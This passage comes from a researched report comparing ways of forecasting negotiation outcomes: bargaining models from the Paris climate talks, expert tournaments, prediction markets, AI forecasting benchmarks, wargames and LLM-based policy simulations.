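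Sprinz and colleagues had noted that every industrialised country wanted a sum below about $175 billion, the bottom of the model's range, and that the countries expected to pay might use a veto. When a model weighs every party's position, the recipients' positions can raise the forecast, even though recipients cannot make anyone pay.

Trading concessions made the problem worse. In a presentation before the conference, Sprinz and colleagues explained that the Exchange Model tends to predict more extreme outcomes when one side cares much more about an issue than the other, because the less interested side gives way in return for something else. When the model allowed finance to be traded only against related issues, its forecast fell from 60 to 41, which was still 21 points too high.

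The experts' average forecast was furthest off on the emissions goal for 2100. Governments set a goal of zero net emissions, coded as 80 on the researchers' scale, but the experts' average was 33. A little more than a third of them expected no goal, about a quarter expected a goal without a number, and almost a third expected zero or negative net emissions. Their average was closest to "a qualitative goal with a roadmap", which hardly any of them had chosen. Averaging positions on a scale hides this kind of disagreement. Reporting a chance of about one in three for a zero or negative target would have been more useful.

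All the models came within 11 points of the outcome. But the Predictioneer's Game forecast of 85 appeared only in the later comparison, because the researchers who ran the model had thought the data too incomplete to make a forecast in advance. The models also predicted a fairly ambitious goal for 2050, but governments agreed on almost nothing for that year. So their accuracy on 2100 may be due more to the high demands of the countries that had taken a position than to how well the models represented the bargaining.

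The experts may have underestimated how ambitious governments would be because they answered in September, before much of the political momentum had built. The models would not have captured that momentum either. Sælen told Pashley that events can change "the mood in the room" in ways models cannot include.

### What had governments agreed?

To calculate these errors, someone has to decide where the final text falls on each scale. Sprinz and colleagues asked 12 outside experts to do this in early 2016, and six replied. On eight of the 13 issues, their answers spanned more than 20 points, a wider gap than the restrictive Exchange Model's average error. The researchers blamed this partly on the limits of an email survey and partly on the text. A member of one large negotiating team told them that much of the follow-up conference in May 2016 was spent working out what governments had decided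 in Paris.

The researchers then coded the outcomes themselves, twice, with almost identical results. They listed the treaty articles behind each score, so readers can check their decisions. But the two codings show only that the team was consistent, and outsiders might have scored the outcomes differently. The coders also knew what each method had predicted, and several had worked on the models. There is no sign that this favoured the models, which did poorly, but using independent coders who had not seen the forecasts would have reduced the risk of bias.

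The scoring of a single clause can change the ranking. The researchers scored the clause on strengthening targets over time at 65, as a binding principle. If they had considered it non-binding, it would have scored 40. The mean error would then fall from 19.5 to 17.6 for the Predictioneer's Game and from 18.6 to 17.2 for the restrictive Exchange Model. Both would beat the guess of 50, which would have an error of 18.5. The collective expert forecast would still be best, at 13.3.

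Negotiators often choose ambiguous wording so that all sides can claim success, which makes forecasts hardest to score on the most disputed points. The text on "binding and non-binding elements" that delegates considered in the autonomous weapons talks would raise the same problem. Forecasters can reduce it by asking about features that two readers could check independently, such as whether a treaty names a sum of money or requires states to submit reports. They can also appoint the people who will score the forecasts before the talks end. Neither step would settle what an ambiguous clause means, but forecasters would know in advance how their predictions will be judged.

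## Forecasting tournaments, prediction markets and AI forecasters

In the Paris study, the experts' average forecast had a smaller error than any of the bargaining models. Forecasting tournaments also average people's judgments, but on hundreds of questions about events that have not happened yet, so nobody can know the answers in advance. Their samples are much larger than those in the experiments on role-play or analogies. However, few of the questions are about what negotiators will write into an agreement.

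### Tetlock's long study of experts

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who questioned the 90% claim for bargaining models, spent almost 20 years collecting experts' predictions. About 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists made some 28,000 forecasts, according to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011). A typical question had three possible answers, such as whether a government would keep, lose or strengthen its position at the next election, and each expert divided ten points among them, as Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*.

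Tetlock scored the forecasts for calibration and discrimination. Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. They discriminate well if they give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day, in a place where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated but does not discriminate at all.

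The average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than simple rules that predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models beat everyone. Accuracy depended little on qualifications, ideology or access to classified information, and more on style of thinking. "Hedgehogs", who applied one big idea to everything and were very sure of themselves, did worse than random guessing. "Foxes", who drew on many sources and expressed more doubt, beat random guessing and sometimes beat the simple rules.

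In an essay for Cato Unbound, Tetlock and Dan Gardner concluded that specialists predict politics little better than attentive readers of a good newspaper. They pointed out that the experts had worked alone, which is "hardly the ideal forecasting method".

### What the Good Judgment Project added

Tetlock then helped to test better methods. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a forecasting tournament between five university teams. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the tournament's first two years, in which volunteers answered 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and forecasters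 could revise their answers until a question closed.

The project randomly assigned volunteers to different conditions. Some took a 45-minute course that taught them to consider reference classes, average several estimates and avoid overconfidence. Some worked alone, while others worked in online teams, where they shared information and criticised each other's reasoning. After the first year, the project put its 60 best forecasters, about the top 2%, into five elite teams and called them superforecasters.

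The table shows average Brier scores for the second year, grouped by when people made their forecasts. The published scores use an older scale from 0 to 2, so they are halved here.

| Condition | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| Team, no training | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| Team, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
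| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

In the middle two weeks, training alone lowered the score by 8%, teamwork alone by 18% and the two together by 28%. The superforecasters' score was 51% lower than that of untrained people working alone. Their lead reflects both selection and working with other excellent forecasters, and the two effects can't be separated because there was no comparison group of equally good people outside the elite teams. But luck does not explain the lead, because lucky forecasters would have fallen back towards the average the following year. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) reports that the superforecasters did not fall back in either of two consecutive years.

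Averaging people's forecasts adds a further gain, as it did for the Paris experts, but the table leaves this out because it shows individuals' scores. *Forecasting Tournaments* describes how the project outperformed the simple average of the crowd by combining training, teams and selection with better formulas for merging forecasts. In the last week of first-year questions, trained people who worked alone but could see the spread of others' forecasts also scored about a fifth lower (lower is better) than those who could not.

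The effects of training and teams are less certain than the table suggests. A later article in the same journal, *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, questions the statistical analysis because of "uncontrolled method variance". Forecasters chose which questions to answer, when to answer and how often to update, so the groups may have differed in more than training and teamwork. Mellers and colleagues had tried to address this by standardising scores within each question, and both effects remained after they controlled for when forecasters answered and how often they updated.

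### Intelligence analysts on their own subjects

Experts do better in studies of their everyday work. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts from intelligence reports and found very good calibration and discrimination. Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones. The analysts worked for Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat and covered the Middle East and Africa, according to *Researchers measure accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Yirka, 2014).

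Mandel and Barnes then examined 3,622 forecasts in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017). The 2,013 forecasts whose wording they could translate into numbers again showed very good calibration and discrimination. The analysts were, if anything, underconfident, since events they called likely happened more often than their wording implied.

Some of the questions were probably easy. Mandel gave an example in Policy Options of a forecast that two countries were "very unlikely" (a 1 in 10 chance) to start an offensive war within six months. Many newspaper readers would have said the same. Mandel and Barnes compared the analysts' forecasts with what happened, but not with outsiders' answers to the same questions, so their results do not show how much the analysts' expertise contributed.

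It is hard to measure whether prediction markets are more accurate than intelligence reports. Stastny and Lehner (2018) compared a prediction market inside the US intelligence community with probabilities that readers inferred from intelligence reports. A commentary, *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, found that the readers' own forecasts were as accurate as the market's, and marginally more accurate after they had read the reports. The inferred probabilities also closely followed the readers' own opinions, so they may have measured what the readers believed rather than what the reports meant.

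### Why experts score near chance in some studies

These results are compatible with Green and Armstrong's experiments, in which unaided experts were barely better than chance. Those experts worked from a short account of a disguised dispute and gave a single answer, while intelligence analysts follow the same countries for years and usually choose what to forecast.

The Good Judgment Project's questions lay in between. Its forecasters could read whatever they liked, but AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* says the questions were chosen so that a reasonable answer would fall between 10% and 90%, which excluded the easiest ones. In the tournament's second year, untrained people working alone scored 0.23 in the first week, hardly better than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% to every two-outcome question. By the last week, their score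 was 0.13. Much of the accuracy in tournaments therefore comes from following events as they happen. Similarly, *Teams better than individuals at intelligence analysis, research finds*, a *Pharmacy Times* article on a related study by the same group, says that people who saw forecasting as a skill requiring practice and constant attention to the news did better.

Forecasters' apparent accuracy also depends on what they are asked and how they are scored. An analyst who gives low probabilities to a list of unlikely wars will usually get a good Brier score, while an equally knowledgeable person who has to pick one of four plausible settlements may be wrong most of the time. A diplomat who follows AI talks has a task like the analyst's when she is asked whether governments will sign a treaty this year. Her task is closer to that of Green and Armstrong's experts when she is asked which of four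 compromises governments will choose, though she knows far more about the case than they did.

### Base rates for crises and for treaty talks

The Good Judgment Project taught its forecasters to start from a base rate. Rao (2026), in *Revenge of the Experts*, shows how to do this for war, using a database of international crises. A case enters the database only if leaders saw a serious threat, had limited time to respond and faced a real possibility of fighting. Since 1945 roughly a quarter of these crises have involved no violence, about a third minor clashes and another quarter serious clashes, while 17% reached full-scale war. The share that reached at least serious clashes depends on the type of crisis:

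| Reference class | Reached serious clashes or war |
|---|---|
| All crises since 1945 | about 42% |
| Began with a violent act | 61% |
| Began with a non-violent military move, such as mobilisation | 19% |
| Began with a verbal, political or economic act | 23% |
| Leaders saw a threat to their state's existence | 69% |
| Leaders saw a lesser threat | 37% |

Suppose one state masses troops on a border without firing a shot, and its neighbour believes its survival is at stake. The base rate of escalation is 19% if the forecaster classifies the crisis by how it began, and 69% if she classifies it by what is at stake. Rao gives no figure for crises with both features, but Bayes' rule gives a rough estimate. The odds for the two classes are 0.235 and 2.23, and the odds for all crises are 0.724. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives odds of 0.72, or a probability of about 42%.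 This assumes that the two features are unrelated, both among crises that escalated and among those that did not, which is doubtful because a violent attack is more likely than a mobilisation to make leaders fear for their state's survival.

A reference class can also be too broad to be useful. Rao notes that most published statistical models cover every pair of countries, and almost none of those pairs are about to fight. The equivalent for treaties would be every subject on which someone has proposed one. A better class would be talks that governments have formally begun, with an entry rule that anyone can apply before knowing the outcome, such as "states have adopted a mandate to negotiate a binding text". The CCW talks on autonomous weapons would not qualify, because states have put off deciding whether the instrument will be binding.

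Within that class, the forecaster could separate talks that need consensus from those that can end in a vote, and talks that a major power opposes from those it supports. These features may matter as much for treaties as the opening move does for crises. To calculate base rates, someone would have to compile a list of negotiations, including those that stopped without a formal end, because a register of existing treaties omits the talks that failed.

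The history of the talks themselves is another possible reference class. If governments have negotiated for ten years without adopting a treaty, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 2 in 13, or about 15%, that they will adopt one within the next two years. The rule assumes that every year has the same unknown chance of success, and that all values of that chance seemed equally likely at the start. It ignores anything that makes the next two years different, such as a new government or a deadline, so the result is only a starting point.

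### Prediction markets on diplomatic outcomes

Traders on platforms such as Polymarket and Kalshi now bet on whether a ceasefire will hold or one state will attack another. Unlike television pundits, they lose money when they are wrong, which gives them a reason to be careful. Rao warns that better base rates will not solve the markets' problems with thin trading, manipulation and insider information. All three could affect a market on treaty talks.

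A market is thin if few people trade in it. Suppose a contract on a new treaty costs 12 cents and sellers are offering only $500 worth of contracts below 20 cents. A campaign group that wants a hopeful headline can spend $500 to raise the apparent probability from 12% to 20%, although nothing has happened in the talks. In a busy market, other traders would quickly sell and push the price back down.

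Insiders have a more mixed effect. A delegate who has seen the draft text can profit by trading on it, which makes the price more accurate. But other traders may stay away if they expect to lose to delegates, which makes the market thinner. The delegate also gains a financial interest in the outcome or timing of talks she is supposed to conduct for her government.

Prediction markets pay out according to the wording of each contract. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, argue that financial settlement on Polymarket filters out ambiguous questions and forces precise criteria. The blogger Scott Alexander disagrees, and in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) he complains that prediction markets and the forecasting website Metaculus are "constantly trying to screw you over by gaming resolution criteria". Ambiguous treaty language makes this worse, because traders on both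 sides of a contract on "a binding agreement" may have grounds to claim the money.

Long waits for a payout also distort prices. Suppose a trader is 95% sure that no treaty will exist in two years. If she could earn 4% a year elsewhere and the platform pays no interest, she should pay at most about 88 cents for a contract that returns a dollar if there is no treaty. If every trader were in her position, the market price would imply about a 12% chance of a treaty, although they all believe the chance is 5%.

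Market prices are still a strong general forecast. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that they had a Brier score of 0.077 on 3,175 resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. But about half the prices in the wider set of forecasts were within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so many of the questions were nearly settled. On 57 questions that superforecasters also answered, they scored 0.083 and the market scored 0.100. Neither result separates diplomatic questions from the rest.

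### AI forecasters and the best humans

AI systems can now answer the same questions without acting out the parties. The company Cassi, for example, has a system that breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and filters out what is irrelevant or old. Several language models then make forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning and produces the final probability.

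ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. In an earlier round, reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the superforecasters did better, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model. By July 2026 the difference between the superforecasters and several AI systems was no longer statistically significant, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi's system had become the first AI system to move ahead of the superforecasters on questions taken from forecasting platforms.

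The human forecasts in this comparison are old. Thirty-nine superforecasters answered once, in July 2024, and the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with systems that answered different questions later. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that these superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally do better by discussing and revising them. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a financial interest in the comparison, but the Good Judgment Project's results support its point about teams. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

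ForecastBench also shows many participants the current market price. Dominus found that 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no better than they would have by copying it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters did better than copying. The institute's own basic models scored 68.1 on a 100-point index when they saw the price and 51.5 when they did not, and always answering 50% would have scored 50. For a negotiation that nobody is trading on, AI systems' scores without a price are more relevant.

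Metaculus provides a more direct test with tournaments that compare a team of ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on the same new questions. The AI systems cannot see the professionals' forecasts. In the table, a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Tournament | AI team's score against the professionals | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
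| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) reports that teams of AI systems and teams of professionals now forecast almost equally well, but the best individual forecasters are still human. Professionals took the top four places in the summer tournament and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

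*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in August, including first, in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to everyone. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such results to exhibition matches. He thinks AI's main advantage is that it can base almost every part of a forecast on explicit base rates and detailed research. A survey of people who build these systems, reported in *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), gives that some support. In one tournament, 40% of the builders of the top 15 systems had them calculate base rates rigorously, compared with 7% in the bottom half of the prize-winners.

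### Few results for diplomacy

The main comparisons of AI with top human forecasters do not show how well AI predicts negotiations. ForecastBench reports results separately for questions generated from data series and those from forecasting platforms. Metaculus's spring tournament included questions on politics, geopolitics, law and AI, but Metaculus broke down the results by question format. The AI team did worse than the professionals on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions and better on numerical ones, though the samples were small.

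A result for diplomacy alone would have been very uncertain. The margin of error for all 99 shared questions in the spring was about 3.6 points either way. If ten of them had concerned diplomacy and scores had varied as much as on the others, the margin for those ten would have been more than 11 points, as large as the professionals' lead in the first tournament.

Other tests do break their questions down by category, but few of the questions are political. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), 76% of the events were about sport and 7% about politics. Li and colleagues tested six models on Polymarket questions without letting them search for information, and only 34 of about 1,500 recent questions concerned geopolitics. On those 34, Claude Opus 4.1 had a Brier score of 0.102 and the newer Opus 4.6 did worse, at 0.229, but the two were close on the full set. Both models are well behind those available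 in December 2026.

*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) tested four models on 25 geopolitical questions, and they were right 84% to 88% of the time. GPT-4.1 had the highest accuracy, 88%, but the worst Brier score, 0.40. These figures are hard to reconcile, because a model on the right side of 50% for 88% of yes-or-no questions cannot have a Brier score above 0.34, even if it assigns 100% probability to every wrong answer. Either GPT-4.1's answers did not match its stated probabilities or the scoring worked differently.

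UNBench, which *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) lists among earlier work, may be the test closest to diplomacy. In it, models predict votes in the UN Security Council, but diplomats have usually finished most of the bargaining over the text by the time of a vote.

A further difficulty is that questions about AI treaties are often conditional, such as how likely the United States is to join a treaty if other states adopt one. Experts Alexander spoke to in November 2026 thought AI systems were still behind the best superforecasters on such questions. He reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

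The other is the speed of AI progress, which both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated. Alexander writes that in the summer of 2026 top forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and that it then did. A forecaster who expects slow progress may misjudge how urgently governments will want rules, or which systems those rules will have to cover.

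## Wargames and policy exercises

Players in a wargame work through a crisis and can take it in directions the organisers did not expect, whereas forecasters in tournaments and markets answer questions someone else wrote. That freedom helps people explore a problem, but it makes the result hard to score as a forecast. The best-known claim that wargamers predicted the future is about American games in the 1960s on bombing North Vietnam.

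### How a wargame runs

A wargame does not have to involve war, so an exercise on trade or treaty talks can count as one. Tecott (2022), of the US Naval War College, makes this point in a review of *Wargaming for International Relations Research*, by Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022).

In a typical Pentagon game, a blue team plays the United States, a red team plays its opponent, and a control group runs the exercise. The teams read the scenario, meet separately and write down their first move, such as an air strike or a diplomatic message. The control group decides the results and gives the teams an updated scenario for the next move. Afterwards everyone meets to discuss what happened. The Pentagon's Sigma I-64 game on Vietnam had two moves and took four days in April 1964, according to the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report*. Each of the game's three teams had about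 15 players.

Deciding the results of moves is called adjudication. Some organisers use fixed rules or dice. In "free" adjudication, which the agency used in 1964, the control group relies on its own judgment. If blue bombs a port, red chooses how to respond, but the control group may decide how much damage the bombs did and how the American public reacted. Tecott warns that adjudicators work under time pressure and sometimes make rough guesses or steer a game toward the result they want, for example to teach the players a lesson.

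In a simulated interaction, the players alone decide the outcome, and organisers repeat the session and score it against a list of possible outcomes. Wargame organisers, by contrast, usually recruit experts, have no such list and run the game once or twice, partly because each game takes so much work. *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) puts the work for each Vietnam game at almost 1,000 hours, about 20 times Green's estimate for ten role-play forecasts. After a single game, nobody can tell whether a second group would have reached the same outcome.

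### The games on bombing North Vietnam

From 1962 to 1967 the Pentagon ran a series of games, code-named Sigma, on American involvement in South-East Asia. The players included very senior officials, such as the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, and the Air Force general Curtis LeMay. Schneider and Ganz report that game after game indicated that bombing would not defeat the communist forces and that the United States would end up in a long and costly war.

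Armstrong cites the bombing games as a successful forecast by role-play. He relies on the journalist David Halberstam, who wrote after the bombing had failed. According to Halberstam, the players found that limited bombing would not achieve American aims, that unlimited bombing had some military advantages, and that not bombing would be better overall. President Johnson chose limited bombing, so only the first finding was tested.

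The game reports are better evidence, because the organisers wrote them at the time. One lesson from the 1962 game was that if American troops went in, "they will be there for some time". This was correct but included no date, casualty figure or probability. In 1964 the game's director wrote that North Vietnam could probably "absorb any quantity of punishment" from air and commando raids. Schneider and Ganz present this as a finding about bombing, but in their quotation the director was describing raids that South Vietnam could carry out at the time. That is a narrower claim than that an American air campaign would fail.

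The Hoover Institution, which holds the reports, makes the much stronger claim that the games accurately predicted the dates on which the United States would start bombing and land Marines at Da Nang. But scenario writers have to put a date on every event, so a match is evidence of forecasting skill only if someone chose the dates because they expected the events to happen then.

It is also unclear how much of the forecast came from the players. The remark about North Vietnam's endurance was the director's judgment. In 1966 the American team and the adjudicators were still arguing about whether bombing could bring North Vietnam to negotiate, and the adjudicators gave public opinion more weight than the American team did. If the adjudicators were right because they understood the war well, some of the credit belongs to expert judgment, as it does when analysts supply the inputs to a bargaining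 model. The United States had also been bombing the North for a year by 1966, so the later games cannot count as advance warnings.

Some games may be remembered only because they happened to resemble later events, while others were forgotten. Senior officials usually took part in three or four exercises a year, according to the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA II-65 Final Report*. At that rate there would have been about 20 between 1962 and 1967, on top of games for lower ranks. If each had a 10% chance of resembling later events by luck, the chance that at least one of 20 would do so is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. Luck is a less convincing explanation for several Vietnam games that agreed with each other, although they may have agreed because the organisers made the same assumptions each time. To estimate a success rate, someone would have to score all the agency's games, including those on crises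 that never happened.

The games seem to have changed few decisions. The CIA director and Under Secretary of State George Ball both recorded that the games had reduced their confidence in bombing. LeMay, Bundy and Defence Secretary Robert McNamara dismissed the games as biased, partly for giving too little weight to air power. Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results reached Johnson. The critics were wrong about Vietnam, but free adjudication made the charge of bias easy to make and hard to refute.

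### Running the same game many times

Researchers have since turned wargames into experiments by repeating them and randomly varying one feature. In *Evidence of the unthinkable*, Reddie and Goldblum (2023) ran an online game 425 times. Three players led fictional countries, two of them with nuclear weapons, and competed for resources and territory over five rounds. The nuclear powers had only high-yield weapons in 209 games, and in the other 216 they also had "tailored" ones, such as precise, low-yield weapons. Fixed rules settled every move, so no adjudicator could influence the result. Reddie and Goldblum also presented similar crises to 208 people in a survey.

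Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, had 580 people play in 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a nuclear state. They told each team, at random, whether it could disable the rival's nuclear command system with a cyberattack (an "exploit") and whether the rival could do the same to it (a "vulnerability"). The table shows how often players used nuclear weapons, or recommended using them in the survey. The percentages for the first two studies are calculated from the published regression results.

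| Study | Condition | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Online game | High-yield weapons only | 73% |
| Online game | Tailored weapons as well | 73% |
| Survey | High-yield weapons only | 33% |
| Survey | Tailored weapons as well | 64% |
| Cabinet game, after an invasion | Neither exploit nor vulnerability | 0% |
| Cabinet game, after an invasion | Vulnerability only | 0% |
| Cabinet game, after an invasion | Both | 11% |
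| Cabinet game, after an invasion | Exploit only | 21% |

The cabinet game contradicted the common theory that states will use their weapons early if they fear losing control of them. Vulnerable teams were more cautious, and the danger came from teams confident in their own cyberattack. But if the four groups were about equal in size, the last two percentages represent only about nine teams.

Tailored weapons made no measurable difference to whether players in the online game used nuclear weapons, but they nearly doubled the share of survey respondents who recommended nuclear use. Respondents could recommend any number of actions. When Reddie and Goldblum counted only each person's first choice, the shares were about 9% and 15%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. They acknowledge that there is almost no real record of nuclear use to check either method against.

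The overall level of nuclear use is clearer evidence that these percentages are not forecasts. Players used nuclear weapons in almost three-quarters of the online games, but only 9% of cabinet teams did so after an invasion, and none did in an earlier, milder crisis. No state has used them in war since 1945. The online players were competing for points, and losing a city had no consequences for them outside the game. Running a game repeatedly can show how a change in conditions affects players' behaviour, but the share of games that end in a strike depends heavily on how the game is designed.

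The cabinet teams had no opponent and did not learn the results of their decisions, because the researchers wanted to compare teams facing identical situations. This removed the adjudicators' influence, but also the exchange of offers and reactions that Armstrong thought made role-play accurate.

Expert players may matter less than organisers assume. Reddie and Goldblum found only negligible differences in nuclear use between games with more and fewer players who had relevant education, knowledge or national security experience. The one exception was that each additional player with a national security background raised by about 40% the odds that someone would use a high-yield weapon. Armstrong cites a 1977 review of political role-playing in which experts and novices also produced similar results. Neither finding shows how a serving minister would act, and Tecott calls it a leap to assume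 that players behave as policymakers would if millions of lives were at stake.

Wargamers disagree about whether prediction should be a goal. Jacquelyn Schneider has written that wargames "are not crystal balls" (quoted in Rocky Mountain Navy, *Wargame SITREP 230322 N5/N7 Plans/Design*, 2023), and she and her co-authors advise designers to aim for realism instead. Tecott replies that realism is useful only because it allows researchers to infer how people would behave outside the game. If repeated games show what causes a behaviour, they should also improve estimates of how likely it is. The experiments support Tecott on the effects of changing one factor, but they don't provide a reason to trust the outcome of any individual game.

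### Exercises about AI

In the game Intelligence Rising, teams play the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies, and compete to develop AI that would transform society as much as the industrial revolution did. Each turn, a team secretly chooses up to two policy actions and decides how to use its research capacity. A facilitator then works out the results, partly by rolling dice. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

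The main lesson of these games is that cooperation is hard. Governments often began negotiating only when the most advanced AI was close, and usually failed to find terms that both sides could accept. In the few games with an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly, the facilitator asked each party in secret whether it would comply or defect, and usually at least one defected. No team in any game delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of safety concerns, although facilitators offered that choice in almost all of them. In about a third of the most recent games, China seized Taiwan's chip factories.

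Some of the lessons follow from the game's rules. One is that governments react too slowly, but the designers built the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early. Another is that China can nationalise its AI companies more easily than the United States can, but facilitators made American teams pass extra checks before nationalising. The players themselves chose to defect and to deploy, so those choices are more informative, though a player who breaks a treaty in a game faces no sanctions afterwards.

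The facilitators also report that players representing China usually acted more consistently than those representing the United States to reduce the risk of catastrophe. None of the in-person games took place in China, and most were in Britain, so this may mainly reflect how people in Britain imagine the Chinese government. The facilitators noticed that even American players found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other.

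Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their evidence. The three facilitators who drew the lessons had also helped design the game, and they had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. The paper describes events as happening "often" or "in quite a few games" and gives no dates or probabilities for the real world, so its lessons contain no forecast that anyone could score. The result on defection could be turned into a forecast, such as "a 60% chance that a party to a US–China agreement limiting AI development publicly accuses another of breaking it within two years", but someone would have to choose the probability.

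The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran a more controlled exercise in 2023. In *Algorithmic Stability*, 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security, responded to a crisis with a fictional nuclear rival. The organisers randomly divided them into a group that knew how far the rival had adopted AI and a group that did not. The groups' initial responses did not differ significantly, and CSIS concluded that AI "does not pose risks on its own". The evidence is much too weak to support that conclusion. With 29 players, the exercise could easily have missed a real effect, and the organisers had scripted the rival to escalate whatever the players did, so it could not show whether AI makes escalation more likely.

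A White House exercise shows how scenarios can leave out an important event. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, had officials work through possible outcomes of an AI race with China, from trade wars to military conflict. The results are classified, so outsiders cannot judge their accuracy. But in a January 2026 interview with The Verge (*Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*), Sullivan said the scenarios had assumed that American controls on chip exports would continue. President Trump instead allowed Nvidia to sell China its H200, the company's second most powerful chip, in return for 25% of the revenue. Sullivan said that not considering this was perhaps "a failure of imagination on my part".

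### Options that nobody had listed

The best argument for wargames is that players come up with moves and misunderstandings that analysts had not thought of. After the 1962 Vietnam game, the red team said it had been trying to win even if that took years, while blue seemed to be trying not to lose. An American planner who took that seriously would have doubted any strategy that relied on the enemy giving up soon. In the CSIS exercise, players wanted to send more surveillance aircraft and sensors to the region to watch the rival, then realised that the rival's automated warning systems might mistake this for preparation for an attack.

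Such discoveries can be valuable even when they are poor predictions. Suppose that in one of ten games on an AI treaty, the players agree to let a neutral country inspect data centres, which no real delegation has considered. If governments have a 5% chance of agreeing to this, the game's outcome is a poor forecast, but a delegation could still benefit from having a response to the proposal ready.

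Wargames could also help forecasters list the possible outcomes of ongoing talks. Organisers could run several games, add any new outcomes to the list, and then ask separate forecasters how likely each one is. Organisers would need to let players challenge the scenario's assumptions, including those about their own government's policy.

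## Simulations run with language models

Language-model agents could repeat a role-play or wargame thousands of times at little expense. A simulation of the talks on autonomous weapons could give each of the 128 states its own agent, so researchers wouldn't have to group them into blocs beforehand.

Simulations are easy to repeat, so researchers can also change one condition at a time. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) ran 320 short games in which agents chose each round between attacking and doing nothing. With two agents, 65% of games ended in war. That share rose to 81% with three agents and to 100% when two agents knew which round was the last. It fell to 42.5% when two agents could send public messages. Chupilkin uses the games to explore theories of conflict and does not claim that states would behave the same way.

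Running more sessions gives a more precise estimate of how the agents behave. If half the sessions end in a deal, the margin of error is about 31 percentage points either way after ten sessions and one point after 10,000. But that margin does not measure how closely the agents resemble governments.

In Green and Armstrong's experiments on eight conflicts, human role-players predicted the outcome correctly about 60% of the time. Repeating the experiments with language models would be a poor test of whether the models are as accurate, because the researchers published the cases with their outcomes and the models' training data may include them. PolicyCast instead tests role-playing agents on AI policy.

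### One prompt against many agents

In *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, Linh Le and colleagues combine PolicyCast's 1,260 AI policies with 711 expert analyses. Models must predict whether a policy will pass, which groups it will affect, and whether each group will gain or lose. The main comparison covers 153 policies from 2024 or later and 34 kinds of stakeholder, such as chipmakers and leading AI labs.

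The researchers used each model in three ways. In the first, one prompt covered all the stakeholders. In the second, each stakeholder had its own agent, which classified the policy as beneficial or harmful to that stakeholder. In the third, these agents also received each other's answers and could revise their own once.

The scores for gains and losses are macro-F1 scores. For "benefit", precision is the share of the model's "benefit" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of actual benefits that it identifies. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "benefit" and "harm", so a model cannot score well by always giving the more common answer. A model that did so in this test would be right 64% of the time, but its F1 would be 0.78 for that answer and 0 for the other, giving a macro-F1 of only 0.39.

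| Macro-F1 for gains and losses | GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt for all stakeholders | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Separate agents | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Separate agents that revise once | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

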